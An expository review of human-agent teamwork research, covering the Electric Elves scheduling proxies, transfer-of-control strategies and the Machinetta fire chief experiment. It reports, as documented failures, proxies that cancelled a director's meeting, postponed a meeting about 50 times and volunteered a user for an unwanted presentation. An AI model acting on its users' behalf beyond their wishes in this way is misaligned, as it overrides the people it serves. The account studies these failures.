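We can also treat the firefighter and her proxy together as the team member. Scerri and colleagues write in these terms when they describe raising the coordination ability of the "RAP-proxy pair" to the level of the rest of the team. This is a sensible engineering definition, and it avoids asking what the firefighter privately intends. It works as long as she and the proxy agree, which depends on her telling it what she is doing.

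### The case for predictability and common ground

Some researchers who study how people coordinate their work argue that teams need more than commitments. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) say that joint activity depends on *interpredictability*, the participants' ability to predict one another's attitudes and actions. This requires common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) add that participants sometimes have to judge how far their activities have progressed so that they can adjust.

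Systems built on joint intentions are weak at reporting progress, because the duty to inform applies only when a goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. Suppose the fire at building 12 will take an hour to put out instead of twenty minutes. The goal is still achievable and relevant, so there is no duty to report the delay. A paramedic waiting to enter the building would want to know as soon as possible, and a human crew would probably mention it. STEAM's designer could make the system send a message by declaring that the paramedic's step depends on the expected finishing time, but only after foreseeing the need.

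Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, object more broadly to adjustable autonomy and several related approaches. They say these all rely on "levels of autonomy", varying which tasks a machine gets according to how well it could do each one alone. They argue that successful teamwork is largely a matter of managing how tasks and teammates depend on one another. Team members need to be able to observe, predict and redirect each other's actions. Handing over a task also changes the work that remains. For example, a five-year-old who helps with the dishes may save an adult some washing, but the adult then has to watch the child.

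An experiment supports this. Students played a version of Blocks World, a game about arranging blocks, with computer teammates. Giving the computer teammate more autonomy did not always improve the team's performance. Sometimes it made the teammate harder to understand, and coordination broke down more often.

Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that designers must build in the capacity for teamwork from the start and cannot add it later as "a thin veneer of user interface widgets". Grosz made much the same point in her remark about patching on teamwork.

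The objection only partly fits the proxies. Machinetta's adjustable autonomy mainly concerns who makes a coordination decision, such as whether to accept a role, which depends on the situation as well as on ability. A proxy that maintains commitments and finds replacements is also much more than a user interface. But a wrapper can pass on only the information its agent makes available. If the designers of a route planner gave it no way to report that it is half finished, or to explain why it chose a route, the wrapper cannot give the planner's teammates that information.

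Scerri and colleagues made their case for the proxies before any of these objections appeared, but it contains a possible reply. They wanted people to depend less on prediction. Because the proxies work to maintain coordination during a mission, a team member doesn't have to behave exactly as the others expected. People are good at judging situations and are unlikely to be satisfied with rigid roles. They may also depart from the team's usual coordination for reasons the proxy has no record of. A firefighter, for example, may have a limitation that prevents her from fighting a particular fire. Scerri and colleagues expected people to be uncomfortable in these teams without "a large degree of freedom".

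When there is time to send updates, team members can rely on them instead of predicting what the others will do. For example, a proxy can reassign a role while a fire engine is still on its way. But if a robot and a paramedic are carrying a stretcher down a staircase, each has to anticipate the other's next step, and messages between proxies would be too slow. Machinetta's plans mostly avoid this difficulty by dividing the work into roles that one member can carry out alone, which suits fire engines spread across a city better than rescuers working side by side.

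Neither side had settled the question by experiment. Scerri and colleagues presented the need for freedom as a hypothesis, and Bradshaw and colleagues called the superiority of designs based on interdependence a "tantalizing claim".

### KAoS: teamwork as explicit policies

Bradshaw also led the group that developed KAoS, a framework for coordinating people, software agents and robots. KAoS expresses teamwork as *policies*. An authorization policy permits or forbids an action in a given context, and an obligation policy requires an action or waives the requirement. The policies are separate from the robots' own programs, and KAoS can check and enforce them through a generic wrapper for each type of robot, so a new robot acquires the team's policies when it joins, without changes to its code.

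KAoS is very similar to TEAMCORE in these respects. The main difference is where the duties come from. STEAM's agents communicate because of a general commitment to the team goal, after weighing whether a message is worth sending. KAoS states each duty as a separate rule, and people can add or remove rules during a mission. Its policies for mixed teams require robots to acknowledge commands, unless the resulting action is easy to see, and to accept commands only from their superiors. A robot must also report when it has finished a task, notify the team leader when its status changes, and tell its teammates when it returns to base because the mission is over. This last rule would have required the helicopter commander to tell its teammates it was leaving.

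The developers demonstrated KAoS on a pier at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, where two people and five robots had to find and catch an intruder. One person, the commander, worked out of sight of the pier, using speech and a map. The other, the lieutenant, was on the pier with two robots in his team. After sending two teams to secure the sides of the search area, the commander spoke to the system to create a policy requiring each team to report when it was in position.

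Later, the lieutenant tried to command a fifth robot that could get through narrow passages. It did not belong to his team, so KAoS blocked the command and told him he was not authorized. The commander then assigned the robot to him, and he drove it with a joystick to reach the intruder. At other times he gave orders as general as "move forward slowly" or as exact as a turn of 45 degrees.

These features meet some of the requirements that Bradshaw's group sets for teamwork. Acknowledgements make the robots more predictable, and the lieutenant could redirect them at whatever level of detail he needed. But somebody has to think of each rule, just as STEAM's designer has to think of each ending condition. The demonstration also relied on a central directory of team members and didn't compare KAoS with proxies on the same task.

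KAoS also has an adjustable autonomy component. If a robot is watching for movement and its camera fails, this component can compare three options: using sonar instead, giving the duty to another robot, or dropping the duty. In practice, the two designs have more in common than one might expect from the argument over levels of autonomy.

### Later systems and the question of teammates

*Robots are Agents, Too!* (Kaminka, 2004) describes BITE, the Bar Ilan Teamwork Engine, a direct descendant of STEAM that puts the teamwork model back inside the robot's control architecture. Many earlier techniques assumed that whatever an agent senses is true, but physical sensors are not that reliable, so BITE processes their readings to deal with uncertainty before the robot uses them for teamwork. BITE also lets people operate and command the robots, and Kaminka's group ran it on Sony's robot dogs moving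 in formation. Designers who control the robot's software can make adjustments such as BITE's sensor processing, but TEAMCORE's designers had set out to work without that control.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, separated teamwork from the task much further than TEAMCORE did. They built an adviser for teams of three people playing a rescue game. The adviser had no model of the game and relied on measures of teamwork from other research groups' programs, including one from Bradshaw's institute that tracked changes in the players' joint activity.

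Of the teams in the wider study, the thirteen that worked with this adviser had the lowest mission scores and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. But they had the best score for collective effort, even compared with teams with a human adviser. The low scores are hard to interpret because these players had generally done worse on skill tests beforehand and their adviser intervened less than any other.

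The effects of individual interventions were mixed as well. When the adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. When it suggested that someone help a player with at least five outstanding requests, such backlogs became less frequent in only 2 of 20 trials. Backlogs had almost no correlation with the final score, so the players may have been right to disregard the advice. An adviser with some knowledge of the game might have taken this into account. TEAMCORE's wrappers were better equipped to do so, since the team-oriented program gave them the team's goals and the order of its tasks.

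Language models have revived interest in people as members of software teams. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025), in *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI*, argue that people can now take part in multi-agent systems as full agents because they can converse with the other agents. Their argument draws on Bradshaw's account of joint activity rather than on joint intentions theory. Bradshaw's account requires participants to be predictable, share common ground and be able to redirect one another.

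They distinguish systems in which people and programs remain separate agents from "Centaurian" systems, in which a person and a program make decisions as one unit. A Machinetta team combines features of both. Its proxies coordinate as separate agents, but a person and their proxy can pass decisions to each other. A firefighter might find it easier to tell her proxy in conversation that she is leaving building 12, but she would still have to remember to do it.

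Whether people and machines can share a goal is disputed. Assaad (2025), in *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that their goals can only be "aligned". People set the overall goal, and developers translate it into functions for the machine to optimise. The person's goals are largely qualitative, while the machine's have to be quantitative. Assaad is writing about army operations that combine swarms of robots with human soldiers. The foreword to the issue of the *Australian Army Journal* (2025) that contains the paper presents the question as whether robots are "teammates" or "tools".

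Assaad's distinction between shared and aligned goals helps explain the proxies. A joint persistent goal has to be the same goal for every member. The proxies have such a goal because they all store the same plan with the same ending conditions, but the members they represent may not share it. The route planner in the evacuation team, for example, computes a path between two points and has no goal of rescuing civilians. The proxies therefore add a shared goal to members' goals that are at best aligned, and the alignment can fail, as it did when the planner's routes suited tanks better than helicopters.

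Assaad recommends defining goals so that it is always clear whether the team has achieved them, as the proxies' ending conditions also require. She adds that goals should have time limits. In a dangerous situation, information may be unusable if one agent returns its data in 10 minutes and another takes 30. A time limit would also help the paramedic outside building 12, because the proxies would have to announce the delay if the plan became unachievable after 20 minutes. However, they would also end a plan that the firefighters could still complete.

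## How a proxy decides whether to ask its own user

In Electric Elves, the office assistant that the TEAMCORE group built for itself, the proxies had to decide when to consult their users and when to act alone. The system began running on 1 June 2000 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents. Nine were proxies, each for one person, and the others did jobs such as tracking visitors' flights and matching people to tasks.

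The group named each proxy Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A proxy tracked its user's location using her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. Each meeting was a team plan, and the proxy's role was to make sure its user arrived on time. If she was going to be late, the proxy could postpone the meeting and notify the other proxies, which notified their users. Proxies also bid on their users' behalf when the group needed a presenter for its weekly research meeting, and they ordered lunch.

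Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes and one attendee is still at her desk. She may be about to leave, or she may have decided not to go, and her proxy cannot tell which. If it guesses, it may cancel a meeting she planned to attend. It could ask her, but Tambe and colleagues expected that a proxy that confirmed every decision would overwhelm its user with trivial questions. She may also not answer, and the other attendees are kept waiting in the meeting room while the proxy waits for her reply.

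Earlier research on adjustable autonomy mostly dealt with one program and one user. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, for example, weighed whether to act or ask, but didn't account for the user failing to reply in time.

### Learning when to ask

The group first tried to have each proxy learn its user's preferences. During training, the proxy suggested a decision and asked whether the user would want it to make such decisions by itself. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into a decision tree, which is a series of tests on the situation that leads to a decision. The tree could use eleven attributes, including the meeting's time and location, the number of other attendees, and how senior the most important one was. A user might let her proxy postpone a chat with a colleague but not a meeting with her director.

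Tambe and colleagues tested the method on 58 real meetings from users' calendars. Five times, they picked 36 meetings at random for training and kept the other 22 for testing. Accuracy rose with the number of training examples, usually to 91% (20 of the 22 test meetings), then levelled off. Users' answers sometimes seemed inconsistent for meetings of middling importance, though the attributes may not have included whatever explained the differences.

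The test measured how well a proxy predicted whether its user wanted to be consulted. It did not cover what happens when she wants to be consulted and then doesn't answer. In use, a proxy that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely while the other attendees wasted their time. The group therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied after five minutes, the proxy did whatever a second decision tree, trained on the user's preferred actions, recommended. This worked better at first, but Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a paper first published in 2002, list four mistakes that followed once the system was running day and night:

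- Tambe's proxy cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's proxy cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced it to decide.
- One proxy postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
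- Tambe's proxy volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had again overgeneralized from a few examples, and he hadn't answered in time to stop it.

With a very large amount of training data, C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that avoided these errors. But the 91% accuracy figure weights all errors equally, and cancelling the director's meeting is much worse than asking one question too many. The time limit made the problem worse because it made the proxy decide in exactly the cases it had learned to leave to the user.

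### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a plan for who holds a decision, in what order and for how long. The plan can include changes to the team's arrangements that allow more time for the decision. It ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

In this notation, H stands for giving the decision to the human user, A for letting the agent (here, the proxy) decide, and D for changing the arrangements, such as by postponing the meeting. In H(5)A, the method that failed, the proxy asks the user, waits five minutes and then decides. Under HDA, the proxy asks, postpones the meeting if it gets no answer, and decides for itself if there is still none. ADH suits a program that may be too busy to decide in time. The program tries to decide first, postpones the deadline if it hasn't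 finished, and finally gives the decision to the user.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, even if the duration of each step is fixed, so the proxy needs a way to compare them.

### How long to wait

The comparison uses four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to answer at a given moment, how much a delay costs the team, and what a change of arrangements costs and achieves. Take the strategy of asking the user and taking the decision back after T minutes. Let

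- Q_user and Q_proxy be the expected values of the user's decision and the proxy's;
- P(t) be the probability density of the user's answering at time t;
- S(T) be the probability that she has not answered by time T;
- W(t) be the cost to the team of having no decision until time t.

If the quality of the decisions doesn't change over time, the expected utility of the strategy is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_proxy − W(T)].

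The integral covers every moment at which the user might answer in time, each weighted by its probability. The last term covers the case in which she doesn't answer and the proxy decides at time T.

The best T can be found by differentiating this expression and setting the result to zero. The outcome is simple if the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long she has had the question. Her answers then arrive at a constant rate r, and the proxy should stop waiting when

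r × (Q_user − Q_proxy) = W′(T),

where W′(T) is the rate at which the cost is rising at time T. The left side is the expected gain per minute from leaving the decision with the user, and the right side is what that minute costs the team.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user answers at a rate of 0.1 a minute, or after ten minutes on average, and that her decision is worth 4 more than the proxy's. After t minutes, the harm from waiting grows by 0.04t a minute, slowly at first and then faster as the people in the meeting room grow restless. Another minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The proxy should therefore wait until 0.04t = 0.4, which is ten minutes.

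| Proxy takes the decision back after | Chance that the user has answered | Expected gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 1.21 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 1.47 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 1.08 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 0.60 |
| Never | 100% | 0 |

A proxy that never takes the decision back always gets the better decision in the end, but the delay harms the team so much that it would have done equally well if the proxy had decided at once. The formula leaves out the harm of interrupting the user. If that harm is greater than 1.47, the proxy should not ask at all.

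The rule gives less time to users who are slow to answer, because another minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer from them. In Electric Elves, users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation and an hour on a Palm handheld. With the invented figures above, the proxy should wait 20 minutes for a user at her desk but less than two for a user it can reach only on her handheld, so a fixed limit of five minutes would be too short for the first and too long for the second.

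The result is different if every minute of waiting costs the same. Waiting is worth 0.4 a minute however long the proxy has already waited, so if the cost is a constant 0.3 a minute, it never has a reason to stop. If the cost is 0.5 a minute, waiting is never worthwhile and the proxy should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude, more generally, that a proxy that has given the user a decision should leave it with her indefinitely if costs don't accelerate and her chance of answering stays constant, even though the total cost may be high.

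A time limit therefore makes sense only if something changes while the proxy waits, as when the attendees grow restless. The user's chance of answering may also change, since a long silence may be a sign that she has left her desk. Scerri and colleagues treat that chance as constant while she stays in one place, and call this a reasonable approximation.

### Buying time

Postponing a meeting returns the team to an earlier point on the cost curve, where the cost of waiting rises more slowly, but it inconveniences the other attendees. In the example, suppose the user has not answered after ten minutes and the proxy can postpone the meeting by another ten. Postponing doesn't recover the cost so far, but it resets the rate at which the cost rises to zero, so the proxy faces the same choice as when it first asked. Giving the user ten more minutes is worth 1.47 more than deciding now, so the proxy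 should postpone the meeting if the inconvenience to the other attendees is less than 1.47.

People find a third delay more annoying than a first, so the penalty for postponing a meeting has to rise each time. If it stayed the same, the argument for postponing would apply again ten minutes later, and again after that, as with the meeting that moved almost 50 times. The proxies in Electric Elves set an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement.

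The extra time is most useful when the user is neither very quick nor very slow to answer. A quick user will probably answer without it, and a user who hardly ever answers won't make use of it. Scerri and colleagues show this for costs that rise exponentially. They also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best in every domain.

To see how often complicated strategies are worthwhile, the researchers generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision makers, one of which could always answer instantly but made the worst decisions. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. When the penalty rose fast, it was usually to give that decision maker a brief chance and then take the decision back. At rates in between, the best strategies varied widely in length. In 70% of the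 problems, the best strategy transferred control more than once. This figure depends on how the researchers drew their random numbers, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real team would need more than one transfer.

### Carrying out the strategy

A strategy chosen in advance can go out of date within minutes. The user may leave her desk, which makes her less likely to answer, or arrive at the meeting room, so that the proxy no longer needs to ask. The proxies therefore chose their actions with a Markov decision process (MDP). Like the COM-MTDP model of team communication, an MDP has states, actions, probabilities and rewards, but it models a single agent that always knows which state it is in.

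For a meeting, the state includes who holds the decision, whether the user has responded, her location, the time relative to the meeting and the meeting's status. Each meeting has about 2,800 states, largely because the designers divided time very finely. The proxy can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or won't attend. It receives a reward if the meeting takes place and a larger one if the user is there. It receives penalties for changing the schedule, keeping people waiting and contacting the user, with a higher penalty for a message to her phone than for a dialog box on her screen.

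The value of a state s is the best total that the proxy can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that may follow. A standard method called value iteration starts with rough values and keeps recalculating them from one another until they settle. The proxy then has a policy, which is a table of the best action for every state. Because each value takes account of what may happen later, the proxy prefers one long postponement to a string of short ones.

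In a sample policy from Chalupsky and colleagues, the proxy asks the user what to do if she has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. If she still isn't there at the start time, it waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. If she answers or moves, the proxy enters a different state and looks up a different action.

Before running the MDPs, Scerri and colleagues put rough estimates of costs and response times in Electric Elves into their formula to predict which strategies would do well. Some of the expected utilities were as follows.

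| Meeting | User's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user active | Away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user passive | Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user passive | Away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

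The enormous losses are unrealistic for an office meeting and come from assuming that the harm from waiting rises exponentially. The order of the strategies is more believable than the numbers. As the formula predicted, the MDPs never left a decision with the user indefinitely, and they usually ended with the proxy deciding. But they also tended to postpone the meeting twice before asking anyone, which the formula did not predict. Scerri and colleagues say that if these early postponements are ignored, the match is exact except for a slight discrepancy in one case. That assessment is generous because the other attendees would notice the postponements.

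In further experiments, the researchers varied the penalties and counted the states in which the policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for rescheduling increased, this number first rose and then fell. When the penalty is low, the proxy can postpone a meeting because a mistake does little harm. When it is very high, the proxy can safely rule out rescheduling. The user's opinion is most valuable in between. Small changes around the settings used in Electric Elves made little difference to the policy, but at other settings they sometimes changed it drastically, so rough estimates may not be good enough in another domain.

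### Reaching the user and letting her set limits

The proxy also has to choose how to contact its user. In the version that Tambe and colleagues describe, it always starts with a dialog box on her screen, which costs almost nothing but is useless if she isn't there. If she doesn't acknowledge the message, the proxy can send it to her handheld or ask a third person, such as the project assistant, to tell her. It uses another channel if

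(increase in the chance that the message reaches her) × (value of the message) > cost of the channel.

For instance, if the assistant would raise this chance by 0.5 and the message is worth 6, the proxy should use the assistant only if that costs less than 3. The proxies learned each channel's cost and reliability from users' feedback on a series of hypothetical messages.

Some users wanted firmer control than estimates of expected utility gave them. They could forbid or require an action or a state. Several forbade their proxies to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user who knew that she would always answer in her office could require the proxy to ask her there. The planning program also applies these constraints backwards, so it rules out any action that might later lead to a forbidden state. When constraints conflict, it gives priority to prohibitions, then requirements, then expected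 utility.

Scerri and colleagues prove that a proxy following the resulting policy will never violate a prohibition if the policy marks the proxy's starting state as safe. The proof covers only events that the MDP represents, so the proxy may still violate a prohibition if something happens that has zero probability in the MDP. Ten constraints collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced planning time by 28%. No single user was willing or able to supply that many, so the constraints could not replace the MDP.

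### Seven months of use

Scerri and colleagues report that ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The proxies monitored nearly 700 meetings and made many thousands of decisions about whether to ask their users or act on their own. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were cancelled or otherwise did not take place as scheduled. The proxies usually handled at least half of these changes without the user's input.

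The group also used auctions to choose presenters for seven research meetings. The proxy acting as auctioneer decided when to stop waiting for bids, but the human team leader could choose the presenter instead. The proxies chose five times and the leader chose twice, in exceptional circumstances such as a guest's first visit. Because the costs and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions, the researchers later found that they could replace the auction's MDP with three lines of code that left the decision with the leader for a time and then closed the auction. In three recorded auctions, the MDP had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the short program would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23%.

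None of the four serious mistakes recurred after the MDPs replaced C4.5. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members also sent each other very few emails about being late. These results are encouraging, but the designers built the second method with the four mistakes in mind, and its users were the designers and their colleagues. The designers did not run the two methods side by side or measure how much time the proxies saved. They also could not tell whether each decision was the best one, because the users' feedback was subjective.

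The proxies changed their users' behaviour too. Some people began arriving a minute or two early so that their proxies wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page, or worried about the credit card numbers that the proxies used to order lunch. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong in the project, reports that the group had set out to study coordination among software agents. Nobody had planned for the problems that emerged with adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms.

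### From meetings to vehicles and combat

Meetings are a low-risk way to test a proxy because people can nearly always postpone them, and a bad decision wastes some time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. An aircraft may be able to circle while its proxy waits for an answer, but a car heading for an obstacle or a helicopter under fire has no equivalent of a 15-minute delay. Without that option, the proxy can only ask or act, and it may have seconds instead of minutes.

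The estimates would also be harder to obtain. The researchers could observe how quickly the same few people answered the same kinds of question over several months. In combat, the attack that makes a decision urgent may also keep the user from answering, so response times from quieter days would be misleading. The MDP also assumes that the user's answer is correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether she will attend a meeting, but a soldier can easily be wrong about whether an approaching vehicle is hostile.

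Scerri and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats each decision in isolation, although a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. This matters little for someone with two meetings a day, but it matters more in a battle, which can produce dozens of decisions in a few minutes.

The researchers compared their formula with one experiment on robots. Michael Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling remotely operated robots and found that the more autonomous ones coped better when the operator neglected them. The formula produces curves of the same general shape. But the researchers made the comparison after the experiment and chose the values that represented each control system, so the agreement shows only that the formula can describe such robots. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara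 and Tambe, 2004) later presented initial results from trying transfer-of-control strategies with a large number of uncrewed aircraft and a small number of people.

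## How Machinetta passes coordination decisions to people

The proxies in Electric Elves mostly asked people about their own plans, such as whether they would attend a meeting. Other coordination decisions affect several team members at once. If two buildings are on fire and only one fire engine is free, an experienced fire chief may be better than the engine's proxy at choosing where to send it.

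In *A prototype infrastructure for distributed robot-agent-person teams*, Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues (2003) argue that earlier proxy architectures took too much responsibility for coordination away from team members. This criticism applies to the group's own TEAMCORE, whose wrappers made commitments and assigned tasks on their agents' behalf. Proxies are reliable at routine work, such as announcing that a plan has ended, but a person may know things no proxy has recorded, or see from a map that two fires are about to merge. Machinetta's designers wanted teams to use both the proxies' reliability and people's knowledge and judgment.

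### Finding someone for a role is itself a role

A coordination protocol such as an auction is a fixed series of actions. One proxy announces a role, the others bid, and the proxy that announced the role picks the winner. A person can take part only where the programmer has provided for it.

Machinetta specifies what the holder of a coordination role is responsible for, but not how to do it. When a team needs someone to fight the fire at building 12, finding that someone becomes a separate role, called a *role-allocation role*. A proxy in this role offers the firefighting role to other proxies one at a time, while a fire chief can look at the map and pick an engine. Either method works because the rest of the team needs only the result.

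When the responsibility for filling a role is itself a role, the team needs no special procedure for handing it over. Proxies can offer, accept, refuse or pass it on like any other role, and a person whose listed capabilities include allocating roles is a candidate for it. An earlier design by Scerri and colleagues came close to this by letting proxies hand a group of contested roles to a command centre.

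Treating role allocation as a role seems to lead to an infinite regress, because somebody must also allocate that role. A fixed rule can stop the regress at the first step. For example, the proxy of whoever discovers a fire could hold the role-allocation role until it either finds a firefighter or gives up and passes the role-allocation role on.

### From offer to answer

Every proxy that receives an offer runs the same adjustable autonomy algorithm:

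1. The offer arrives, and the proxy adds it to its beliefs.
2. The proxy checks whether its team member is capable of the role. If not, it refuses immediately.
3. If the member is capable, the proxy decides whether to ask.
4. If it asks, it accepts or refuses the role according to the member's answer.
5. If it doesn't ask, it makes the decision itself.
6. If the answer is yes, the member has the role. If it is no, the offer can go to another proxy.

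The capability check spares people pointless questions, so a paramedic is never asked about roles that only a fire engine can perform. But if the list of capabilities omits something the paramedic can do, her proxy will refuse the related roles without telling her, and she will have no chance to correct it.

The third step involves the same considerations as in Electric Elves, such as how much a question would bother the person and how likely she is to reply promptly. For the fifth step, *Coordination Advice* (Schurr, Scerri and Tambe, 2004) describes a simple rule from a later office version, in which the team has to give a presentation. The proxy estimates the person's *capability level* from her ability to do the task and the number of roles she already has. If the level is above a threshold set for that role, the proxy accepts the role and notifies her. Otherwise it refuses the role and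 passes it on.

The same algorithm can serve both people who do the work and people who direct it, so the designers did not have to write a separate mechanism for each. For example, a firefighter's proxy may receive an offer to fight a fire, and the fire chief's proxy may receive an offer to find a firefighter.

### When every proxy refuses

The team can fail to fill a role even if every proxy follows this algorithm correctly. In the office example, the presentation has three parts. All three scientists can present the introduction, but only the second can demonstrate the program, and only the third can present the conclusion.

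Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scientist has a capability level of 0.8 for any role they can do, that each role they already have lowers it by 0.3, and that the threshold is 0.6. If the second scientist's proxy receives the introduction first, it accepts and her level falls to 0.5. When the demonstration is offered, her proxy refuses because 0.5 is below the threshold, and the other two refuse because their scientists can't do it. Anyone who sees all three lists can solve this by giving the introduction to the first scientist. The proxies consider one role and one person at a time, so they may never find that solution.

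According to Schurr and colleagues, teams coordinate by approximate methods because optimal ones take too much computation. Since no member can observe everything, a team often can't detect that its methods are working badly, and even if it does, it may not know what to do.

Making role allocation an explicit role helps the proxies detect when they have failed to fill another role. The holder's job is to get that other role filled, and it can count the proxies that have refused. When all the capable members have refused, the holder has failed at its job, just as a fire engine with an empty tank has failed at fighting a fire. Because the team can then look for someone else to do the allocating, such as the fire chief, Machinetta's designers only had to teach the proxies to recognise that they had not solved the problem.

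A setting called *maxAsked* determines what share of the team must be offered a role before the role-allocation role goes to a person. At 0%, the person gets it immediately. At 100%, the proxies try everyone first. If the setting is infinite, they never refer the problem to a person.

### Starting and ending plans

When a proxy's beliefs match the conditions for starting or ending a plan, it can also let a person decide whether to do so instead of going ahead by itself.

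| Decision | What raises it | Why a person might decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes a role | Enough proxies have refused it | She can see a swap that frees the right member |
| Whether to start a plan | Beliefs match a template | She suspects a false alarm, or wants to keep engines in reserve |
| Whether to end a plan | Beliefs match an ending condition | She thinks the goal is still worth pursuing |

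Passing these decisions to a person is useful only if the person can disagree with the proxies, so the proxies have to work with decisions that their own algorithms would reject. Suppose all the proxies believe that building 12 has burned down, which makes the plan to save it unachievable, but the chief keeps the plan open because he has heard that people are sheltering in the basement. Under their usual rules, the proxies would end the plan as soon as they rechecked its termination condition. They therefore have to store the chief's decision as a belief that overrides that condition.

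Role assignments raise the same problem, because Machinetta's proxies keep looking for better assignments while the team is working. If the chief sends an engine that isn't the closest, its proxy may immediately offer the role to a closer one and undo his choice. The proxy can't tell whether he knows that the closer engine's route is blocked or has misread the map. Deferring to him completely would make the team act on his mistakes, but he has no real authority if the proxy can overrule him.

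### The fire chief experiment

The group used its simulated city to test referring decisions to a person. The fire brigades were software, and a human volunteer played the fire chief. The chief had two windows on his screen. One showed a map with the known fires, the brigades and their assignments. The other listed the role-allocation roles the proxies had given him. When he clicked on one, he saw each brigade's distance from the fire, water level and current role, and could choose a brigade. His information came from messages to his proxy, so the map could be out of date.

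There were either 3 or 10 brigades, and maxAsked was 0%, 100% or infinite. Three people served as chief, after several practice runs each. A run lasted 100 steps of 30 seconds, or 50 minutes, and the data represent 20 hours of running time with a person involved. The score measures how much of the city burned, so lower is better. Schurr and colleagues give these averages, with standard deviations in parentheses:

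| When the proxies asked the chief | 3 brigades | 10 brigades |
|---|---|---|
| First (0%) | 58 (3.56) | 52 (19.09) |
| Last (100%) | 73 (16.97) | 42 (14.00) |
| Never | 74 (0.71) | 73 (4.24) |

With 3 brigades, asking the chief first worked best, and asking him last was hardly better than never asking. With 10 brigades, asking him last worked best. The group attributes the difference to his workload. In the small team, he received about 400 role-allocation roles per run under either setting, so asking him first gave the team a head start without adding to his work. In the large team, he received many more roles when asked first than when asked last, and the group concludes that the extra work outweighed the head start.

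The chief's workload may have changed only in the large team because ten brigades can fill more of the roles themselves than three can. Three brigades in a burning city are soon busy, so most roles would reach the chief even if the proxies tried the brigades first. With ten brigades, going to the chief first means he also has to deal with roles the brigades would otherwise have filled.

The published figures for his work are less tidy than this explanation.

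| Brigades | maxAsked | Firefighting roles | Roles given to the chief | Tasks performed | Tasks performed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 116 | 401 | 27 | 23.29 |
| 3 | 100% | 146 | 407 | 24 | 16.02 |
| 10 | 0% | 103 | 864 (716 in the text) | 67 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 100% | 98 | 563 | 41 | 48.06 |

Schurr and colleagues give the chief's load in the third row as 864 in their table and 716 in their text, so it rose from 563 by either 53% or 27%. The chief received a new role about every four seconds, and every seven or eight seconds even in the easiest configuration. No one could read the distances and water levels and choose a brigade at that pace. He also received far more role-allocation roles than there were firefighting roles, so the same fires presumably came back to him repeatedly.

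The last percentage in the third row must also be wrong. In the other rows, the percentage is roughly the number of tasks performed divided by the number of firefighting roles. In the third row, 67 out of 103 is 65%, not 14.49%. This affects the explanation because the large team performed more tasks when the proxies asked the chief first (67) than when they asked him last (41). If overload hurt the team's performance, it must have made the chief's decisions later or worse, since it did not reduce the number of tasks performed. Alternatively, he may have been choosing from an outdated map while the brigades' own proxies had current information.

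The scores also vary too much to settle the matter. In the large team, asking first and asking last differ by 10 points, with standard deviations of 19 and 14. Twenty hours is enough for 24 runs. Even if the researchers divided them evenly among the four configurations that involved the chief, 10 points would be about one standard error, a difference that chance alone often produces. Some of the averages may rest on fewer runs. Two scores that differ by d points have a standard deviation of d/√2, and four of the six standard deviations fit this formula for whole-number differences of 24, 1, 27 and 6 points. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if those four averages came from two runs each.

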